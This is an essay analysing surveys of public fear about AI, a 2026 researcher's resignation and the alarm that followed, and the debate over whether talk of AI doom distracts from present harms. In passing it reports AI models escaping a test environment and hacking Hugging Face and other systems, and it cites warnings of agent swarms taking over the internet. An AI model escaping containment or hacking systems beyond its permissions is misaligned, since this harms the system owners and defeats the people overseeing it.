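The gradual loss of agency is harder to poll because there is no single event to ask about. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) approached it through questions about purpose and independent thought, in a national survey that Elon University ran on 14–18 May 2026. Sixty-four percent agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 percent preferred the opposite statement, that it would free people to find greater purpose. These figures add up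 to 100, so people with no settled view are counted on one side or the other. On questions with a middle option, opinion was less lopsided but still pessimistic. Forty-six percent were not confident that people would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advanced, 15 percent were confident, and the rest were neither.

Rainie and Anderson also asked chatbot users about their own behaviour. Thirty-nine percent said they were becoming too dependent on the systems for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22 percent said they had felt manipulated. These answers are closer to experience than the forecasts in the extinction polls. People could also still change the habits they describe, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would continue even if individuals wanted to resist it.

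Katherine Ognyanova reports in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (August 2026) that people are fairly comfortable giving AI a role in important decisions but do not want it to make "the final call". People can fear AI having that authority without believing in superintelligence.

People are most widely pessimistic about more familiar harms. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys from that year, of about 1,300 adults each, on AI's likely effects in thirteen areas over the next ten years. Sixty-nine percent expected a bad effect on privacy, 61 percent on children's safety online and 58 percent on jobs. Medical research was the exception, with 57 percent expecting a good effect and 16 percent a bad one. Takeover was not among the thirteen areas, so we don't know how it would have ranked.

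### Young and old, users and non-users

In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Most of that gap may have had little to do with AI. The younger group was also about twice as likely to be concerned about the human race ending from any cause (62 percent compared with 29), and the gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasion. But age made no difference to concern about nuclear weapons and world war.

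Pew's question about daily life shows a different pattern. In 2021, only 31 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 43 percent of those 65 and over. By June 2026, the share was 55 percent among the young and 59 percent in the oldest group, while people aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned, at 47 percent. Concern among older Americans had mostly stopped rising by 2023, but among the young it has kept rising. Jobs are one likely reason, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment over twenty years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Gallup found the same shift, with 47 percent of adults under 30 saying that AI did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024.

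Surveys seem to conflict on whether people who use AI worry about it more than people who don't. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. By summer 2026 the pattern had apparently reversed. In Annenberg's survey from 16 June to 19 July, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Heavy users in Chapman's survey also worried less.

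Part of the answer is that the polls asked different questions. A programmer who likes what AI does for her but fears where it leads would look optimistic in Annenberg's poll and frightened in YouGov's. The users have also changed. Frequent users in early 2023 were probably younger and more interested in technology than most people, but by mid-2026, 79 percent of Annenberg's respondents had used AI in the past month. Even heavy users were divided, with as many expecting a positive effect as a negative one. Rutgers University found that 48 percent of daily users described themselves as worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

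Even where AI users are less worried than non-users, it is unclear whether using AI reduces worry or less worried people are more likely to use it. David Brancaccio, who reported the Chapman results for Marketplace, said he could not tell from the data. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its surveys, so it could check whether those who started using AI between interviews became less worried.

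### Party and country

Other survey questions show a gap like the one between liberals and conservatives on YouGov's extinction question, and the gap started to open before the alarm. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Forty-six percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

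The gap between the parties is wider for strong answers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose among liberals but stayed about the same among conservatives. Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, and if his view had any effect on his supporters, it may have kept their concern from rising.

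Party is still a poor guide to any one person's fears. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, combined answers about sixteen different concerns and found no significant effect of politics on overall worry about AI. Its model, based on people's background characteristics, explained only 8 percent of the differences in their worry. A combined score can hide a partisan split over extinction, but the low figure suggests that most of what makes someone afraid of AI lies outside the categories pollsters usually report.

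Comparisons between countries measure general optimism about AI more than fear of a takeover. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together surveys from more than 30 countries. People in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and trust their own governments most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are less optimistic and more sceptical. As with Japan's friendly robots, people can be optimistic about AI and still fear losing control of it. Trust in regulators could even help explain the optimism, if people think the danger is real but expect their government to handle it.

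### How much the fear matters to people

People may report a fear when asked but seldom think about it otherwise, in which case pollsters say the issue has low salience. In the same month that 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about extinction, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI, 21 percent worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. It also warned of "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot about matters they have hardly considered.

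Some answers about AI do reflect views people already hold, however. Annenberg asked the same people twice, about four months apart, what effect AI would have on the country, and the correlation between their answers was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second, while one near zero would be expected if people made up a view each time. The question was general, and opinions about extinction may be less firm.

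Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, while expectations about AI's effect on the country barely changed. In 2026, writers at The Argument discussed what might make AI matter as much to people when they vote as it does when they answer polls. They compared the issue to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how much the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, one of the participants, worried that "a crisis" would be what changed people's minds about AI.

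## How did one resignation become a worldwide alarm?

The alarm began on the evening of 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Better-known researchers had been giving much the same warning since 2023, but none had reached nearly as large an audience.

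### The days around 8 September

The AI industry had already had an uneasy summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards self-improving models was risky. He favoured both voluntary slowdowns and rules binding every company.

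Coxon posted a thread two days later. It was his first post on the site, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also said that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who chose sensible words for the press expressed fear in private.

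Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, answered the same evening. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. But the British radio station Gaydio also quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about a superintelligence emerging as AI built smarter versions of itself, the process Good had described in 1965. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years, and that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

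On Wednesday the story reached broadcasters and politicians. Fox Business published McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones wrote to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to ask for a treaty on superintelligence.

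The BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the 10 percent figure that day. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), he said it seemed a reasonable guess, that 1 percent would be silly, and that nobody really knew how to make the estimate. He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years but now thought it might come in ten or less. Coxon appeared on CNN that night. Zeteo reports that he told the presenter Anderson Cooper he was less afraid of what models could do now than of people using AI to make AI more intelligent.

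By Thursday the question of whether AI could really kill humans within a decade had reached Pakistan, where The News International took it up in *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini (2026) writes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that, for the first time in her job as an AI reporter, a friend in a group chat of journalists who did not cover technology asked what she thought about "the impending AI apocalypse".

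On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's own chief executive, Amodei, joined the warnings with an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Public First began its poll for Politico the next day. On 16 September Hinton briefed senators at the Capitol. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports Hinton's argument that a system could adopt the goal of getting rid of people as a step towards some other goal, even if nobody meant any harm.

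### How a signal grows

In 1988 the American geographer Roger Kasperson and his colleagues published a framework called the social amplification of risk to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar, while others that kill many people attract little notice. Their model, borrowed from communications theory, starts with an event, such as an accident or a report of a danger. Messages about the danger pass through "amplification stations", the people and institutions that interpret them and pass them on, and each station may strengthen, weaken or alter them. The public's reaction then has ripple effects, which spread from those directly involved to a company, an industry and eventually society at large. According to Kasperson and his colleagues, messages are more likely to be amplified if there are many of them, if people dispute them, if they are dramatic, and if their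 words have strong associations.

The September episode combined hacks that machines had actually carried out with a resignation over a danger that nobody had yet seen. Kasperson's group, which included the psychologist Paul Slovic, argued that a small accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of what is coming. Passengers learn little new about trains from a crash that kills dozens, but a minor failure in an unfamiliar technology may make people suspect that nobody has it under control. This would explain why the Hugging Face hack mattered so much, even though its fallout may well have been "exceptionally limited", as Sharp (2026) puts it in *Some of All Fears*, a sceptical look back at the episode. As Forlini notes, people now had a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

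Anyone could repeat the warning in Coxon's post. It gave a deadline and implied that every reader was a potential victim, but it did not explain how the killing would happen. Hubinger did not explain this either, according to a BBC News report reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly, so readers could imagine whatever they already feared.

Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, according to Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert also suspects that Coxon asked safety campaigners to spread the word. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the day Coxon posted. Lambert considers this ordinary, opportunistic publicity and thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the news to travel so far.

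Hubinger and Marks then made the warning more credible by confirming much of it from inside the company, and a third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Journalists, politicians and celebrities picked up the warning, and it spread through group chats. Even the OECD's public database of AI incidents, which lists failures of AI systems, included the resignation in an entry with an AI-written summary, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

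Opponents also amplified the warning. The computer scientist Cal Newport considered the talk of extinction "deranged", but he titled his reply *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a more frightening headline than most of the reports had. Anyone who read only the headline would have thought an AI company had threatened mass murder. In the article, Newport argues that the real concern is a narrow class of agents, which companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave to run unsupervised for days. He thinks companies could simply stop building them.

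The pressure fell first on Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. By Thursday it was promoting its "strongest safeguards", in the words of City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and the investor Azeem Azhar had said that an honest company would list extinction among the risks in its prospectus. The demands of Sanders and Jones also put pressure on the rest of the industry.

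Researchers can use the framework to show how the alarm grew, but not that it was exaggerated, although the word "amplification" could suggest that. They can compare the reaction to a familiar hazard with the number of accidents and deaths, but there is no such count for human extinction by AI. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could use the same framework to ask why society had played down the earlier warnings.

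### Why this warning and not the others?

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier warnings from inside the industry. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and said that "the world is in peril".

| Warning | Reach | Had companies disclosed the hacks? | Opposition to data centres in the US |
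|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation, May 2024 | 6.1 million views | No | Barely noticeable |
| Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours | No | Becoming a majority |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | More than 1,300 signatures | Yes, at least OpenAI's | Majority |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | More than 150 million views in two days | Yes, at several companies | Majority |

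One person can view a post several times, so view counts don't show how many people saw it. Lichtenberg nevertheless writes at one point of "over 100 million accounts". The gap between Coxon's and Sharma's view counts is still far too large for repeat views to explain.

A quotable number is the easiest cause to rule out, at least for the first surge, because Coxon's post did not contain one. The number was in Hubinger's reply, which had about 10 million views when the BBC reported on it, while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put Coxon's post at over 115 million the same day. Similar numbers, including Hinton's, had also circulated for years. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified loss of control. Hubinger's figure was probably more useful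 to editors, who could put it in a headline.

Insiders had spoken under their own names before. Leike and Sharma had, and the heads of the three leading companies had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. But in September, unusually, a senior employee who was staying in his job publicly agreed with one who had just left in protest, within hours. That made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. Coxon also told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which weakened the suspicion that he was talking up their value, although he still had shares in OpenAI. The post was already famous when that interview came out, so news of the shares he gave up cannot have started the surge.

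Unease about AI in ordinary life had been building for longer. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters felt worse about AI than about ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, and lists job losses and cyberattacks among mainstream worries. Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Three trackers found that majority opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resent an industry may be quick to believe the worst of it. But anger about an electricity bill is no particular reason to fear extinction, and a mood that built over months cannot explain why the alarm came in one week.

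The hacks are the explanation that best fits the timing. They happened after Leike and Sharma had left and before Coxon did, and unlike job losses or electricity prices, they bore directly on his claim that companies could lose control of their systems. Forlini and Lambert both name the Hugging Face hack as a cause. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) directed readers to an article about agents hacking systems without human input. None of this is direct evidence of what moved the public, because these journalists were not reporting the reasons people gave for sharing the post.

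The employees' letter is the main difficulty for this explanation. More than a thousand insiders signed it, and it appeared after OpenAI's models had escaped and opinion had turned against data centres, yet it caused no comparable alarm. One difference is that Anthropic and Meta had not yet disclosed their own hacks. The language also differed. The letter asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, which sounds like a request for a research programme, while Coxon wrote that AI could "kill us all". Vagueness may also have hurt Sharma, who warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to The American Bazaar. PC Gamer made fun of his letter and quoted a commentator who called the AI safety resignation "a distinct literary genre".

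Luck surely played a part as well. Lichtenberg draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often. A few early shares by prominent accounts can start a cascade, and an equally good post may go unnoticed without them. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence either way about the danger.

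### What the headlines changed

Journalists soon blended Coxon's and Hubinger's claims. Coxon had reported, without giving a probability, what other people believed could happen by the end of the decade. Hubinger had given his own probability for a period about twice as long, and tied it to a kind of AI that did not yet exist.

*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and credited the result to Coxon, although the summary under the headline distinguished the two men's claims. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance by September 2036 would imply only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030, a date for which Hubinger gave no figure. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) attached Hubinger's longer period to Coxon's words. 凤凰网 attributed Hubinger's estimate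 to Coxon, so Hinton seemed to be agreeing with a number Coxon had never given.

Other reports named the right speakers but dropped their qualifications. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by reporting that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", though only Coxon had named that deadline. Further down, it said that nobody was describing an imminent threat. The headline of Forlini's Fortune column said Coxon claimed that AI could kill everyone by 2030, but he had attributed that belief to the people building it. Lambert thinks many of these developers do believe it, but is not sure they are a majority.

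Hubinger's statement that present models posed little risk was easy to overlook because it was not in the post that gave his number. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces that post in full and also reports this qualification. But its headline drops "more than", and its introduction says that the 10 percent applies "without proper safeguards". That wording makes the danger sound like one that companies know how to prevent, when Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

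Marks warned of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase broad enough to include a takeover that people survive. Both Nolan and City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quoted the phrase without the words in parentheses. A reader would have come away with only the fear of extinction, even though the summer's hacks were better evidence that companies could lose control of AI than that AI would kill anyone.

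Coxon's main argument was the most distorted in the retelling. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but had not called it fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on for fear that a rival would move faster, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to carry on. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried that a company in a race would eventually have to cut corners.

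That is a claim about incentives, and people can debate it without agreeing on how likely extinction is. It also makes the lack of documents in Coxon's thread less surprising. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Forlini complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI-assisted biological attacks seriously. He feared that an argument about the end of humanity would draw attention away from them.

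## Does talk of doomsday distract from present harms?

Lambert worried that talk of extinction would crowd out attention to other dangers, and this worry has been common since 2023. Researchers use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from the harms AI does now.

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues summarise its two complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The first is that doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that these stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about what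 to regulate. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied that people can worry about two things at once.

Alex Hanna, who researches the labour behind AI, and the linguist Emily Bender began with present harms in their 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. These included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that directs regulators' attention to "imaginary scenarios". They also called the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy, a claim that became harder to defend after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in 2026. But the distraction hypothesis doesn't depend on that claim, because a real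 danger can also draw attention away from others.

### Concern, money and time

People who call talk of doomsday a distraction may mean that the public will worry less about present harms, that funders and researchers will neglect them, or that lawmakers will run out of time for them. These claims need different evidence, since voters could stay just as worried about deepfakes while their legislature spent a whole session on superintelligence.

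Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their two colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funding follows whatever society considers a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on the same concern.

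They also argue that work on present harms does not get in the way of preventing extinction, while rules designed to stop a future superintelligence may do nothing about present harms or make them worse. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly. They do not want research on extinction to stop, and they concede that the subject has at least drawn policymakers' attention to AI safety.

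The accusation returned in May 2026, when Bender told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Six days after Coxon's post, the science writer Philip Ball repeated a warning from Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, that claims about extinction may create a "smokescreen", whether or not anyone intends it. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball lists fraud, child abuse images, copyright violation and political deepfakes among the dangers that such claims may hide.

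### Testing the effect on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

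Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms, and another about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they were asked about *capability*, or how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable a problem was with how serious it would be, so in the second they asked separately about *likelihood* (the chance of the problem occurring within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). The third experiment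 used all three measures.

As intended, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. A rise of 0.31 on a ten-point version of the question was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms.

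| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

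A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With so many tests, some would reach significance by chance, and the adjusted p-values correct for this.

Six of the seven effects are positive, including the only one that is significant after the correction. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because one alarming story about a technology makes others easier to believe.

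The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after the correction. A biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the same group rated present harms as somewhat more likely, and neither effect reappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than the flat denial in their title.

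Participants were also more worried about present harms than existential ones to begin with. In the third experiment, they rated present harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of both kinds about equally.

The experiments have two main weaknesses as a test of public concern. First, participants could rate every danger highly, whereas the distraction hypothesis is about attention, which people have to divide. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank risks, but tested the hypothesis using the ratings. Second, reading five headlines is very different from living through months of news coverage.

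The data are also from 2024, before AI agents broke into real companies' systems and before Coxon's post. Still, the alarm does not seem to have made people forget everyday harms, because Quinnipiac found their expectations about daily life almost unchanged.

These experiments do not test what funders or legislators do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

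### Which warnings make people act?

When people do have to choose between dangers, extinction ranks low. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Fifteen times, each respondent saw four of the eighteen messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

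Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. If existential risk is the weakest of these themes, it is unlikely to distract most people from jobs or children.

But a forced choice shows only which message is stronger, so the losing message may still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health, and different extinction messages might have scored higher. Respondents also said what would move them, but nobody checked whether they later acted.

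Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the result. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and they wrote the paper to help campaigners build public demand for AI regulation. They believe the danger of extinction is real, not a distraction, but they want campaigners to start with jobs and children because laws passed for those reasons could also reduce catastrophic risks. They want to use concern about present harms to get protection from future ones, which is almost the reverse of what *Nature*'s editors feared.

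They also compared Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data fluctuate with the news, and their data end before the alarm of 2026. Coxon's post later showed that a warning of extinction can attract an enormous audience, though getting people to act is harder.

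A longer argument can change some minds about extinction. On 11 March 2026, Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a Harvard book event. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

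Before the event, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at about 50 percent, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. Afterwards the median was about 70 percent. Respondents chose from ranges, and the median moved up by one, which looks like a large jump because the ranges were broad. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the fifteen who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

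The audience was not typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93 percent already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, and only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running the survey. Kestin and Soares did not ask about bias, jobs or deepfakes, so nobody knows whether the people who were persuaded became less worried about those problems.

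### The argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the case for distraction in newspapers, blogs and interviews, where they seldom spell out every step. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as a formal argument, along with two other popular objections to the fear of extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so this is not a neutral referee's report. Their version runs as follows:

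1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, it leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
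3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it would account for both the investment and the fear. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) disagrees. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he writes that every time campaigners warn of extinction, venture capitalists "toss in billions more", but he offers no data that separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products. Even if he is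 right that fear has made AI companies richer and more powerful, that is a different problem from a lack of attention to present harms.

Executives are prominent in the debate, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement, and that executives' money and power give them influence anyway. The tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, usually by downplaying the dangers.

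The evidence on how companies frame the discussion is thin on both sides. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive publicly called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. These two cases show that companies do not always talk about the distant future, but not what they usually do. Amodei's essay of September 2026 has since put a future danger before a very large audience, so this part of the first premise looks stronger now than when Swoboda and colleagues examined it.

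The second premise fails as it stands. All four effects could occur without any distraction, for instance if the extra investment paid for work on both kinds of risk. Richards and colleagues say that attention is finite, which might supply the missing step. But that implies only that something must receive less attention, and it could be a subject unrelated to AI rather than deepfakes or biased software.

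Some measures help with both kinds of danger. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which a government might introduce after a chatbot harmed a child. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, 2023) that taking the larger danger seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing bias and abusive language from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction, so people who worry about different risks would spend the same budget differently.

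### Did money or lawmakers' time move?

Critics would not need the two premises if they could show that resources had moved away from present harms. The few funding figures available do not show this. The Ford Foundation gave Hanna's employer, the Distributed AI Research Institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. The foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on society.

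These grants show that funding did not collapse immediately, but organisations that study present harms might have received even more without the talk of extinction, because interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August 2023 may have been decided on before the extinction statement. Marcus puts the funding of groups concerned with extinction at close to a billion dollars, without giving a source. Even an accurate total would not show how much of that money would otherwise have gone to research on bias or labour.

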